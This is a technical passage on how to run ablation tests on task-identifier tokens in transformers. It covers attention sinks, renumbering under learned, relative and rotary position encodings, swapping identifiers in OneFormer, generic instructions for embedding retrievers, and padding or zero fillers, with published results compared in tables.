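BOS attracts attention both because of its embedding and because it comes first. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, separated these effects by swapping BOS with the 16th token in texts of 64 tokens. The table shows the sink measure at each position.

| Model | First position, BOS there | First position, BOS moved | BOS in 16th place |
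|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.3% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

In the two Llama models, an ordinary word in first position became a strong attention sink, and BOS remained one after it was moved. In Mistral, the sink depended mostly on BOS itself.

The effect of the first position seems to come from the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, while every later token receives a mixture of value vectors. To test this, Kiya and colleagues left out BOS and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The sink measure at that token rose from 0.7% to 84.0% in Llama 2 7B and from 0% to 50.9% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 3.7% to 15.1% in Mistral. Peng, Li and colleagues found that in Llama, feed-forward layers in the first two blocks amplify the unmixed output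 into a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every input, and heads in later layers attend to it.

A task identifier at the front of a text-generating model's input may therefore become a sink, whatever task it names. When an experimenter deletes it, the next token moves into first position. A model like Llama can probably use that token as its sink, but a model that always had an identifier in front may fail as badly as the small models that always had BOS there. The BOS experiments don't show which outcome to expect. Their results also don't apply directly to encoders, where the first token can attend to the whole input. The translation tag that dominated FCLL's attention map was in an encoder, and deleting it did little harm.

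### What happens to the positions

Shortening the sequence by one token usually has little effect. A head that spreads its attention evenly over *n* tokens gives each of them a weight of 1/*n*, and deleting one token raises the remaining weights to 1/(*n* − 1). This is an increase of 25% in the five-token example from the introduction, but only 0.1% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

The effect of renumbering depends on where the identifier was and how the model encodes positions. The table covers the original example, [TASK] x1 x2 x3 x4, and a version with the identifier in the middle, x1 x2 [TASK] x3 x4.

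| Input | Positions of x1 to x4 | Distance x1 to x2 | Distance x2 to x3 | Distance x1 to x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier at the front | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Deleted from the front | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Deleted from the front, numbers kept | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Identifier in the middle | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Deleted from the middle | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Deleted from the middle, numbers kept | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

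With *learned absolute positions*, deleting the identifier from the front changes x1's input from *e*(x1) + *p*₁ to *e*(x1) + *p*₀, where *e*(x1) is its embedding and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are position vectors. The inputs for x2, x3 and x4 change similarly. If the identifier always came first in training, *p*₀ was never added to an ordinary word's embedding. Deleting the identifier from the middle changes only the inputs for x3 and x4. If the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers, their input vectors stay the same in both cases.

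With *relative encodings*, only the distances between tokens matter. In ALiBi, for example, each head lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance. Deleting a token from the front leaves the distances among x1 to x4 unchanged, so renumbering has no effect. Deleting one from the middle brings each token before the slot one step closer to each token after it, which affects four of the six pairs: x1–x3, x1–x4, x2–x3 and x2–x4.

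*Rotary encoding*, which most current open models use, has the same property. The model rotates the query vector *q* of the attending token and the key vector *k* of the token it attends to, by angles proportional to their positions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, write the consequence as

(*R*ᵢ₊Δ *qᵢ*)ᵀ (*R*ⱼ₊Δ *kⱼ*) = *qᵢ*ᵀ *R*ⱼ₋ᵢ *kⱼ*

where *Rₙ* is the rotation for position *n* and Δ is a shift applied to all positions. The shift cancels out. For example, x1 and x3 start with rotations of θ and 3θ, and have 0 and 2θ after deletion from the front. The difference is 2θ both times.

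Many prompts start with BOS, followed by the identifier. Deleting the identifier leaves the distances among the words unchanged but moves them all one position closer to BOS. This probably doesn't harm the attention sink. Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of another, randomly chosen position. Across five models, the sink measure rose in two and fell by at most 2.4 percentage points in the others.

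### Tests with shifted positions

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of position numbers directly by shifting them without deleting any tokens. This *phase shift* adds *k* to every position number, so a sentence of *n* tokens occupies positions *k* + 1 to *k* + *n* instead of 1 to *n*. The paper tested how well four kinds of model with learned positions could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. GPT-2, OPT and BART got much worse as *k* increased, while RoBERTa was less affected. In GPT-2, over 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity without any shift.

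At first, all the models did poorly. RoBERTa and similar models read a classification token, CLS, at the start of each input, and the shift had moved it along with the sentence. Returning CLS to its usual position improved the results significantly, even though this left a gap of 100 positions before the sentence (1, 102, 103 and so on). Part of the apparent damage from shifting the sentence therefore came from moving CLS, and its usual position seems to have mattered more than its distance from the words. Putting an end-of-sentence token before the sentence improved the results again, probably because such tokens separated sentences in training.

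Training can make a model that uses absolute positions much less sensitive to shifts in position. In *SHAPE*, Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) added a random offset to all position numbers while training a translation model. They then joined ten sentences into one input and moved the first sentence to the end. This lowered the BLEU score for that sentence's translation by 1.45 points, compared with 8.07 points for an ordinary model.

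Later tests included models with rotary position embeddings. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) shifted three sentences by up to 10 positions. The shifts had a negligible effect on Llama, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral, and GPT-2 kept the same top prediction for moderate shifts.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, tested 33 models on tasks such as copying words and adding small numbers. The 12 models with absolute positions lost between 13 and 52 percentage points of accuracy when all positions moved by 256. The 21 models with rotary encoding or ALiBi changed only 40 of 948,000 answers across all shifts that preserved the distances between positions.

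Barbero's small models follow the Llama 2 design, which uses rotary encoding, and BOS was at the front, so renumbering can't explain their collapse. The same is true of Gemma. GPT-2 and OPT use absolute positions, so deleting BOS shifted every word by one position, but their perplexity did not rise. Much larger shifts do harm them. GPT-2 and OPT learned from packed text in which a sentence could start almost anywhere, so a model trained on separate inputs that always start at the same position may be less tolerant of a shift.

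The distance between tokens matters under every position encoding. In a control condition, Zhang and colleagues left the first part of the prompt in place and moved the rest 64 positions further away, which changed accuracy by up to 44 percentage points, even in rotary and ALiBi models. They tested no gap smaller than 16 positions, so the effect of deleting one token from the middle is unknown, though presumably much smaller.

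Renumbering positions in a rotary model can have a tiny effect because of rounding. Wang and colleagues found that shifting positions changed Llama 2 7B's attention slightly in bfloat16, a compact number format that many models use. Most of the difference came from the first token, and the difference disappeared in the more precise float32. An experimenter who finds a tiny effect should therefore repeat the test in float32.

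### Controls for deleting a task identifier

| Control | Side effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Delete the identifier but keep the original position numbers | Renumbering, by comparison with ordinary deletion |
| Delete a token of no interest from the same place | The cost of having one token fewer there, whatever the token meant |
| Delete the identifier but keep another token first | The loss of a familiar first token and attention sink |

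Keeping the original position numbers is most useful for models with absolute positions and for identifiers in the middle. In a rotary model with the identifier at the front, it should have no effect, so any sizeable difference points to a programming error or to rounding. After a deletion from the middle, it preserves the original distances between the remaining tokens but leaves a gap in the numbering. A head that attends to the token one position back therefore has no token at that position when it processes x3.

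Deleting a token that carries no task information, for comparison, is harder to do well, because a slot that always held an identifier in training has no neutral token to delete. The nearest substitute is a fixed token beside the slot, such as a punctuation mark in the prompt template, and it has to receive about as much attention as the identifier. The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token would be a bad choice in Gemma 7B, since deleting it does so much damage that almost any identifier would look unimportant beside it, falsely suggesting that the model doesn't depend on the identifier.

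An experimenter who deletes the identifier can fill the first position with BOS, provided the model was trained with it. If the prompt already starts with BOS, it can stay there. Suppose a rotary model scores 80 with its identifier, 50 after ordinary deletion, and 74 after deletion with BOS in front. The missing first token then explains about 24 of the 30 points lost, leaving at most about 6 for task information. The added token has some effect of its own. When Peng, Li and colleagues put a second BOS before the text, the loss of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.66 to 2.68, and with eight copies it reached 2.93. Overwriting the identifier's slot is a different intervention, in which even a zero vector can act as a weak attention sink.

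An experimenter can also move the identifier instead of deleting it, as Kiya and colleagues did with BOS. The task information remains in the input, so a drop in performance suggests that the change in position caused it. In a text-generating model, the identifier has to stay before the output. Even then, words that now precede the identifier can no longer attend to it, so the model processes them without the task information.

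## Swapping one task's identifier for another: OneFormer

Unlike deletion, replacing the identifier with another task's keeps the sequence length the same and fills the slot with a vector the model saw in training. In *OneFormer*, Jain, Li and colleagues (2022) ran this test on an image segmentation model, which divides photographs into labelled regions. They found that removing the identifier had a far smaller effect than swapping it.

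### One token for three kinds of segmentation

OneFormer performs three tasks. They differ in how they treat *things*, which are countable objects such as cars, and *stuff*, which is shapeless background such as road or sky. For a photograph of a street with three parked cars, the correct results are:

- *Semantic segmentation*: one region per category. The three cars form a single "car" region, and road and sky get a region each.
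- *Instance segmentation*: a separate outline for each car, and nothing for road or sky.
- *Panoptic segmentation*: a separate outline for each car, plus the regions for road and sky.

The user chooses a task with the phrase "the task is panoptic", "the task is instance" or "the task is semantic". OneFormer converts the whole phrase into a single vector, the task token, and uses it to build its *queries*. A query is a vector that ends up proposing one region and a category for it. The large version of the model has 250 of them:

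1. The model makes 249 copies of the task token.
2. A two-layer transformer updates these copies with information from the image.
3. The task token itself joins them as the 250th query.
4. A decoder compares all the queries with the image in nine further stages, and each query then yields a region and a category, or "no object".

The task information therefore enters through 250 queries. Deleting only the query added in step 3 would probably have little effect, even if the model depended entirely on the task token, because the other 249 would still have started as copies of that token.

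During training, the program picked one of the three tasks at random for each image and derived the correct answer from the image's panoptic annotation. Training on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 2,975 training images, took 90,000 steps of 16 images each. Each image therefore came up about 480 times, or about 160 times with each identifier, so no pairing of image and identifier was unusual for this model.

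### Three scores

Each of the three tasks has its own score, from 0 to 100. All three scores use *intersection over union* (IoU), which measures how much a predicted region overlaps the true one. IoU is the area that the two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

*Panoptic quality* (PQ) is the score for panoptic segmentation. A predicted region counts as a match if its IoU with a true region is above 0.5. For each category,

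PQ = (sum of the IoUs of all matches) / (matches + ½ × false regions + ½ × missed regions)

and the final score is the average over all categories. *Average precision* (AP), for instance segmentation, measures how well the model finds and outlines individual things, and whether it has more confidence in its correct outlines than in its wrong ones. *Mean IoU* (mIoU), for semantic segmentation, pools all the pixels of a category before it measures the overlap. A model that merges three cars into one region therefore loses nothing on mIoU.

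### Results of the swap

Jain and colleagues gave the trained model each identifier in turn and calculated all the scores each time. The table shows the results on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 100 categories of things and 50 of stuff.

| Identifier | PQ | PQ, things only | PQ, stuff only | AP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic | 49.3 | 49.6 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Instance | 33.1 | 48.8 | 1.5 | 35.9 | 26.4 |
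| Semantic | 40.4 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 25.3 | 57.0 |

(The 49.3 is probably a misprint for 49.8. That is the average of the two partial scores, weighted by the number of categories, and Jain and colleagues give 49.8 for the same model elsewhere.)

With the instance identifier, the model almost stopped marking the background but outlined objects nearly as well as before. With the semantic identifier, it marked the background as well as ever but merged neighbouring objects, so AP fell by about ten points. Each task's score was highest when the identifier named that task. The swap therefore made the model perform a different task well, rather than disrupting its computation in general. Similarly, Qu and Watanabe's translation model returned fluent Dutch instead of German.

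### The choice of donor

The result of a swap depends on the *donor*, the task whose identifier the experimenter borrows. Jain, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Appendix for OneFormer*, report the same test on Cityscapes. Arranged by the task that the user wants and the identifier that the model receives, their results form a task-by-donor matrix:

| Task wanted | Panoptic identifier | Instance identifier | Semantic identifier |
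|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic (PQ) | 67.2 | 25.6 | 56.9 |
| Instance (AP) | 45.3 | 45.6 | 27.2 |
| Semantic (mIoU) | 83.0 | 6.3 | 83.0 |

The six swaps lowered the score by 41.6, 10.3, 0.3, 18.4, 0.0 and 76.7 points. The average drop of about 25 points represents none of them well and mixes three different scores. An experimenter who used only the panoptic identifier as the replacement would find drops of 0.3 and 0.0 and could conclude that the model does not use its identifier. Using only the instance identifier would make the same model look extremely dependent on its identifier.

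Swapping in the panoptic identifier lowers the scores so little because, as Jain and colleagues point out, panoptic segmentation includes the other two tasks. Its output already contains the separate objects needed for AP and the background regions needed for mIoU. A swap between tasks with overlapping answers can therefore make the model look independent of the identifier when it isn't. Testing the full matrix of swaps reveals this, and three tasks require only six swaps.

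The size of the drop also depends on the mix of categories in the test set. Under the instance identifier, the stuff categories scored close to zero on both datasets. They make up a third of the categories in ADE20K but 11 of 19 in Cityscapes, so PQ fell by about a third on ADE20K and by 62% on Cityscapes. The larger drop doesn't mean that the Cityscapes model responds more strongly to its identifier.

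The missing background categories alone do not explain the full fall in mIoU from 83.0 to 6.3. If the eight categories of things had kept an average IoU of 80, the mean would have been about 34. In the example images, the model recognised the things fairly well but gave the background wrong labels. It probably labelled some road and buildings as things, which would lower the scores for the thing categories as well.

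### Removing the task token

Jain and colleagues tested the removal of the token on Cityscapes, along with other changes to the model.

| Version | PQ | AP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 67.2 | 45.6 | 83.0 |
| Without the task token | 66.5 | 43.3 | 82.9 |
| Without the learned text context | 62.7 | 45.0 | 82.8 |
| Queries start as zeros instead of copies of the task token | 65.8 | 44.5 | 83.1 |

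The paper's text gives a 2.7-point drop in AP without the token, but the table gives 2.3, which matches the scores. The published version, *OneFormer* (2023), has the same mismatch.

These drops are far smaller than the effect of the swap. The main paper reports the swap on ADE20K and the removal on Cityscapes, but the gap also appears on Cityscapes alone, where PQ was 66.5 without the token and 25.6 with the instance identifier.

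The more important difference is that the model without the token was almost certainly a new model. Jain and colleagues don't explicitly say that they retrained it, but the row on the learned text context implies that they did. The text context belongs to a part of the network that compares the queries with written descriptions of the image during training. The finished model runs without that part, so removing the text context from a trained model would change nothing. But PQ fell by 4.5 points, so they must have trained a new model without it. They presumably did the same for the task token. The text context also shows how different the two measures are, since it was valuable in training but the finished model doesn't use it.

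It is less clear how much of the task token they removed. They write that they took out each component "one at a time". If they dropped only the 250th query, the others still started as copies of the token, so the new model still had its task information. If they removed the token everywhere, the queries also lost their task-based starting values, and one would expect this version to do no better than the one whose queries started as zeros. It did worse than that version on AP but 0.7 points better on PQ. The PQ gain could be chance, because the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

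Even if the new model had no task information, a small loss would make sense. It could learn to produce a panoptic segmentation every time, which would serve all three tasks. Jain and colleagues' results for a smaller OneFormer trained only on the panoptic task support this. Its identifier never varied and so carried no information, yet it scored 41.4 PQ, 27.0 AP and 46.1 mIoU on ADE20K, compared with 41.9, 27.3 and 47.3 after training on all three tasks. The larger loss in AP without the token may come from the semantic examples, in which the correct answer merges objects of the same category. Without an identifier, the model could not tell when to merge them. A translation model can't compromise in this way, because no single sentence is a correct translation into both Dutch and Romanian. One translation model retrained without the tag scored 0.56 BLEU.

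### Steering and need

A swap measures how far the output changes when the identifier names another task. Measuring how much the model depends on the identifier requires a separate test without any instruction.

Li and Janson give an example of how much the two can differ. A classifier has two possible inputs and two labels, and it depends entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the component's information is missing, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0, and its loss is infinite. The component carries the same information in both cases, so the loss differs only because the classifier is confidently wrong rather than uncertain.

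Giving OneFormer the instance identifier when the user wants a panoptic segmentation is like inserting the value from another input. PQ falls from 67.2 to 25.6, which shows that the identifier controls what the model does and is good evidence that the model uses its content. Removing the identifier could have a smaller or larger effect. If the trained model fell back on panoptic segmentation, PQ would stay near 67.2, and if it fell back on instance segmentation, PQ would be near 25.6. If the missing vector disrupted the model's computation, PQ could be lower still. Jain and colleagues did not test this, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the task token as a required input. Replacing the task's name with padding or a neutral phrase would be closer to removing the identifier than replacing it with another task's name.

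An identifier can also steer a model that could manage without it, and MiniGPT-v2, the model that answers questions about images, shows signs of this. When Chen and colleagues asked it for a "brief description" of an image without an identifier, the descriptions had an average length of 56.5, presumably in words. When they added [grounding], the identifier for captions with marked objects, and asked for as much detail as possible, the average was 18.9. The identifier apparently affected length more than the wording did, even though either wording made clear that the user wanted a description. Because the wording changed along with the identifier, the comparison doesn't isolate the identifier's effect.

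### When the combination is new to the model

OneFormer suits this test unusually well because its training paired every image with every identifier. In many other models, swapping in a familiar identifier can still produce an unfamiliar input. For example, the medical model *Uni-Med* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used the identifier [cls] for classifying photographs of skin lesions and [refer] for locating an organ in a scan. The skin photographs never came with [refer], so replacing [cls] with [refer] would create a combination that was absent from training, even though each part was common there.

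The instruction would also conflict with the identifier. The prompt for skin photographs is a request for one of seven categories, while [refer] is for tasks answered with coordinates. If performance fell, the model might have followed the identifier, or the conflict might have disrupted the model. Scoring the output on the donor task too, as Qu and Watanabe did with their translations, can partly separate these explanations. This requires a correct donor-task answer for the same image. The Cityscapes annotations include correct answers for all three tasks, but a photograph of a skin lesion may contain no organ to locate.

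Translation has the same problem. If a model was trained to translate Italian only into English, replacing the English tag with the Romanian one tests it zero-shot, on a direction it wasn't trained on. A poor result may mean that the model can't translate Italian into Romanian, even if it recognised the tag correctly.

### Retraining MiniGPT-v2 and Uni-Med

Removing identifiers before training had small effects in two other models. In MiniGPT-v2, the average drop in score was 1.2 points, with the largest drop on questions about spatial relations. However, all six test sets consisted of questions about images, for which Chen and colleagues used the same identifier, [vqa]. The comparison therefore did not test whether identifiers help the model choose between tasks. A harder test would use the ambiguous requests for which they introduced the identifiers.

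Uni-Med uses two signals to identify the task. One is a text identifier in the prompt, such as [vqa] or [refer]. The other is a *vision-level task token*, a learned vector for each task. This token goes to the *connector*, which converts image features into input for the language model. The connector contains five small networks, and the task token helps determine how much weight each gets. Zhu and colleagues trained versions with and without each signal. The table gives each version's percentage gains over a baseline whose connector has only one such network.

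| Task signals | Questions about images | Locating objects | Naming objects | Writing reports | Classification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.9 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Text identifiers only | 2.3 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 21.2 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Vision-level tokens only | 1.7 | 15.7 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Both | 2.2 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 8.0 |

Text identifiers raised the average gain by 0.7 percentage points on their own, but by only 0.2 when vision-level tokens were also present. Vision-level tokens raised it by 1.8 points on their own and by 1.3 when added to the text identifiers. The two signals seem to overlap somewhat, as the language tag and the language-specific weights did in translation. The instructions also make most of the tasks clear. For example, "Where is liver?" hardly needs [refer] in front of it, although one training prompt for the same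 task was just "Liver".

The averages combine changes in opposite directions. Text identifiers alone reduced the gain in locating objects from 9.9% to 5.2% but increased the gain in writing reports from 16.4% to 21.2%. Some of this may be chance. In longer training runs of the final model, the score for chest X-ray reports had a standard deviation of 2.50, compared with a baseline score of 18.55. A change of one standard deviation in this dataset alone would shift the overall average by about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the text identifiers added and about as much as the vision-level tokens added to a model that already had text identifiers.

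## Substituting padding or neutral wording for the task instruction

Replacing a task's identifier with another task's gives the model wrong information. To test the effect of missing information instead, an experimenter needs a filler that names no task, such as neutral wording, padding, or a token the model was trained to treat as "no task given".

### A generic instruction for search models

Text-embedding models for search are a good place to test neutral wording. These models convert the query and each document into vectors, then rank the documents by their cosine similarity to the query, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Many also take an instruction with the query that describes what to look for. This instruction serves the same purpose as a task-identifier token but is several tokens long. The documents get no instruction, so changing it alters only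 the query's vector.

Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, replaced the instructions for eight search tasks with "Given a query, find relevant documents". They did this for three models trained with instructions: GTE Qwen 7B, GTE Qwen 1.5B, and Promptriever (8 billion parameters). Each task had its own collection of documents.

Their main measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model places relevant documents nearer the top of its first ten results. If a query has only one relevant document and the model ranks it in place *r* of the top ten, the score is 1/log₂(*r* + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. If the document ranks below tenth, the score is 0.

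On average, the generic instruction lowered the scores of all three models. GTE Qwen 7B lost the most and GTE Qwen 1.5B the least. Promptriever lost about 0.015 from a score of 0.318. In four tasks, all three models changed in the same direction:

| Task | Original instruction | Test queries | nDCG@10 with the generic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem Retrieval | "Given a math question, find theorems that are relevant to it" | 69 | Lower (largest overall drop) |
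| Legal QA | "Given a query, find relevant legal documents which satisfy the requirements" | 6,753 | Lower |
| StackExchange | "Given a question, find relevant documents that can help answer it" | 107 | Lower |
| Clinical Trial | A request for trials that suit the patient whose medical history forms the query | 113 | Higher |

The results for the other four tasks differed between models. The legal result is probably the most reliable, since in a test with 69 or 113 queries, a few queries can determine whether a small change is positive or negative.

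The large drop on theorems makes sense because a mathematical problem resembles other problems more than it resembles the theorem that solves it, so retrieval depends on the instruction. The gain on clinical trials is harder to explain. The query is a long patient history and the collection contains only trials, so the original instruction may have added little, and its wording may have moved the query's vector in an unhelpful direction.

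The result depends on the measure, too. Killingback and Zamani also calculated recall, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first 1,000 results. The generic instruction lowered average recall for both GTE models but raised it slightly for Promptriever.

Promptriever also shows the difference between relying on instructions and benefiting from them in training. Lion DS 8B, which has the same architecture but was trained without instructions, scored 0.179. Promptriever's lead is therefore 0.139, and removing the task-specific wording lowered its score by about a ninth of that. Killingback and Zamani suggest that following instructions at search time may not be the main reason for its lead. Its training data also included documents that were wrong only because of a detail in the instruction, which may have taught it to judge relevance more finely. The two models differ in other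 ways, including the version of Llama 3 they started from. Promptriever's training instructions were also longer and more specific than the benchmark's, so the benchmark's instructions may have helped it little in the first place.

### Why the drop may be too small

If a collection contains only theorems, the model will return a theorem whether or not the instruction says "find theorems". The instruction therefore matters less than it would in a search engine that also holds textbooks, forum posts and homework questions. If performance on such a collection drops only slightly when the instruction is replaced, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't depend on it.

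Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, studied this problem in eight other embedding models. They tried 47 instructions on ARCChallenge, where the model must find answers to science questions. Seven were relevant to the task, such as "Retrieve the answer to the question." The rest included instructions for unrelated tasks, vague requests and random typing.

In seven of the eight models, the relevant instructions as a group scored significantly higher than the irrelevant ones, but many irrelevant instructions scored just as high. Depending on the model, only one to four of the seven highest-scoring instructions were relevant, compared with about one if seven were picked at random. In one of the strongest models, the nonsense instruction "asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm" was among the top results.

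To find out why, Myntti and colleagues measured how far each instruction moved the query's vector:

displacement = 1 − cos(vector with the instruction, vector without it)

They averaged this over all queries. In seven of the eight models, the instructions that moved the vector least tended to score highest, with rank correlations between −0.59 and −0.85. An instruction could do well on this test by having almost no effect, because the collection contained only answers and the one most similar to the question was often right.

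They then made the test harder by adding a paraphrase of each query to the collection. A paraphrase is very similar to the query but is the wrong kind of text to retrieve. A reworded question, for example, does not answer the question. On ARCChallenge, most models then almost never ranked a correct result first, whatever the instruction. The models did better at finding a sentence's translation, where two of the eight kept a best score above 95% and the others fell to between 25% and 67%.

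The weakness comes at least partly from training. Myntti and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, on examples in which such paraphrases were wrong answers. The table gives the share of questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, for which the correct passage ranked first.

| Model | Passages only | Unrelated questions added | Paraphrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4% | 68.5% | 1.4% |
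| Fine-tuned | 70.6% | 70.2% | 47.0% |

A generic instruction would probably look harmless in the original model in both conditions. The model hardly needs an instruction when there are only passages. With paraphrases added, it fails even with the correct instruction, so its score can barely drop further. The paraphrase test would work much better on the fine-tuned model, whose score is high enough to show a drop. For a benchmark like Killingback and Zamani's, a simpler improvement would be to merge the eight collections, so that a model without its instruction could return the wrong kind of document.

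### What generic wording leaves in place

Generic wording is preferable to random typing as a filler because its results are easier to interpret, even though random typing can score as well as a proper instruction. The GTE models take input in a fixed template, with the word "Instruct" before the instruction and "Query" before the query. A generic instruction fits this template and resembles the instructions used in training, so if the score falls, the missing details are the most likely cause. A fall after random typing is harder to explain, because the typing itself may have moved the vector to an unusual position.

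However, generic wording such as "Given a query, find relevant documents" still specifies that the task is a search, the input is a query and the results should be documents. Myntti and colleagues counted a very similar phrase, "Retrieve text based on user query", among the relevant instructions. The substitution therefore measures the value of the original instruction's details, not of the whole instruction. A model could depend heavily on being told to search rather than, say, group texts by topic, and this test would not detect it.

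The generic wording also removes more information for some tasks than for others. For theorems, it removes both "math question" and "theorems". For legal questions, it removes little more than the word "legal", and the queries themselves name a US state and ask about housing law. The relative sizes of the performance drops are therefore weak evidence of which task is hardest for the model to recognise.

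The generic instruction is also shorter, at 6 words compared with 11 for theorems and 13 for clinical trials. In the GTE models, the query follows the instruction, so the shorter wording makes it start several positions earlier. In Promptriever, the instruction comes after the query and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so changing the instruction cannot affect how the model processes the query. An experimenter can avoid this difference in length by writing a neutral phrase with as many tokens as the original instruction. Trying several neutral phrases also helps, because any single one may happen to move the vector in a helpful or harmful direction.

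### Hidden padding

Neutral wording suits models that read instructions in ordinary language. For a single identifier such as "<2es>", there may be no neutral word that the model has ever seen in that slot, and padding is the usual alternative. Its effect depends on whether the *attention mask* hides it. Suppose padding replaces the identifier in [TASK] x1 x2 x3 x4, and the mask covers it:

1. For each token, an attention head computes a score for every slot it can reach, including the padded one.
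2. The mask adds a very large negative number to the score of the padded slot.
3. The head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The padded slot gets a weight of zero, and the other weights grow until they sum to one.
4. The words x1 to x4 keep position numbers 1 to 4.

No other token can attend to the padded slot, so replacing the identifier with padding is equivalent to deleting it and keeping the old position numbers. Both also have the side effect of removing the attention sink from any head that used the identifier as one.

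Some programs calculate position numbers by counting only the visible tokens. In that case x1 moves to position 0, and hidden padding becomes identical to deletion. An experimenter who chose padding to preserve the positions should therefore print the position numbers to check them.

### Visible padding

If the mask leaves the padded slot visible, step 2 no longer applies and the other tokens attend to the padding token. If x4's attention score for the padding token equals its score for each word, x4 gives 20% of its attention to each of the five slots, and a fifth of the head's output comes from padding.

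The model has probably never learned to use the padding vector. The mask hid padding during training, so training could not adjust the vector through attention, and it may still have its random starting values. Some programs keep it at zero, which makes visible padding the same as zero ablation at the input. In models that share one embedding table between input and output, training does change the padding vector, but mainly by making padding an unlikely output. A large drop in performance after this substitution may therefore be spurious dependence, caused by the unfamiliar vector rather than the missing task instruction.

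Other models use a single token for padding and for the end of a text. That token's vector was learned in training, but the token has a meaning. If the model was trained on long streams of joined documents, the token marked the boundary between unrelated documents. At the very front of the input it may be fairly harmless, because documents in training often followed such a token. In the middle of a prompt, it could lead the model to ignore everything before it. A program that masks every padding token can also hide genuine end-of-text tokens elsewhere in the input.

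### A comparison of zeros and visible padding

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, ran the same evaluation with zeros and with visible padding, replacing ordinary text tokens rather than task identifiers. They were comparing methods that estimate how much each input token influences a language model's next word. For each method, they overwrote the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that it ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. A good method should find tokens whose removal causes a large fall.

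In the main evaluation, the researchers replaced the tokens' embeddings with zeros. As a check, they repeated it using each model's padding embedding, leaving the slots visible and the length and positions unchanged. They wrote that they avoided beginning- and end-of-text tokens as fillers because these can act as attention sinks. However, the Qwen filler is both the padding and the end-of-text token, so the Qwen results don't fully meet that aim.

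The table gives results on LAMBADA, a collection of stories whose last word the model predicts. "Influential" tokens are those chosen by Fisher Scope, one of the three methods the paper proposes. Each number is an average over the three percentages, and a more negative number means a larger fall.

| Model | Random tokens, zeros | Random tokens, padding | Influential tokens, zeros | Influential tokens, padding |
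|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.26 | −0.41 | −1.32 | −1.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.23 | −0.34 | −1.17 | −1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −0.51 | −1.77 | −2.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −0.54 | −1.41 | −1.86 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.42 | −0.63 | −1.67 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.29 | −0.25 | −1.81 | −0.52 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their main finding doesn't depend on the filler. One of their methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama and Qwen, their methods also kept their ranking relative to the older ones, which is good evidence for the conclusion in those two model families.

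The Gemma results are less reassuring. In Gemma 3 1B, overwriting influential tokens with zeros did four times as much damage as overwriting random ones. With padding it did only 1.3 times as much, and all the methods scored within 0.01 of each other, so a tie for first place tells us little about which is best. On the second dataset, German sentences with their English translations, padding in random slots lowered this model's score by 0.85, compared with 1.04 for the best method, so most of the damage seems to have come from the padding itself, regardless of which tokens it replaced.

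The size of the fall also changed in every model. Padding in random slots did more harm than zeros in 10 of the 12 combinations, and both exceptions were in Gemma 3 4B. Visible padding is therefore not generally a milder replacement than zeros. A task identifier fills a single slot, so padding it might do less harm than in this test, which replaced up to a fifth of the input with copies of one strange token. The random-token control would still be useful for an identifier. If padding an unimportant slot lowers the score nearly as much as padding the identifier's slot, the drop is weak evidence about the effect of removing the task information.

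### Unknown and mask tokens

Some models have an "unknown" token for words outside their vocabulary. In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) replaced words with this token instead of deleting them to test which words mattered to two text classifiers, BERT and DistilBERT. In their example, the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07. It rose to 0.12 when they deleted "is" from the sentence, but only to 0.08 when they replaced "is" with the unknown token. This is a single example with an ordinary word, but a smaller change is what one would expect when the slot and the other words' positions are kept.

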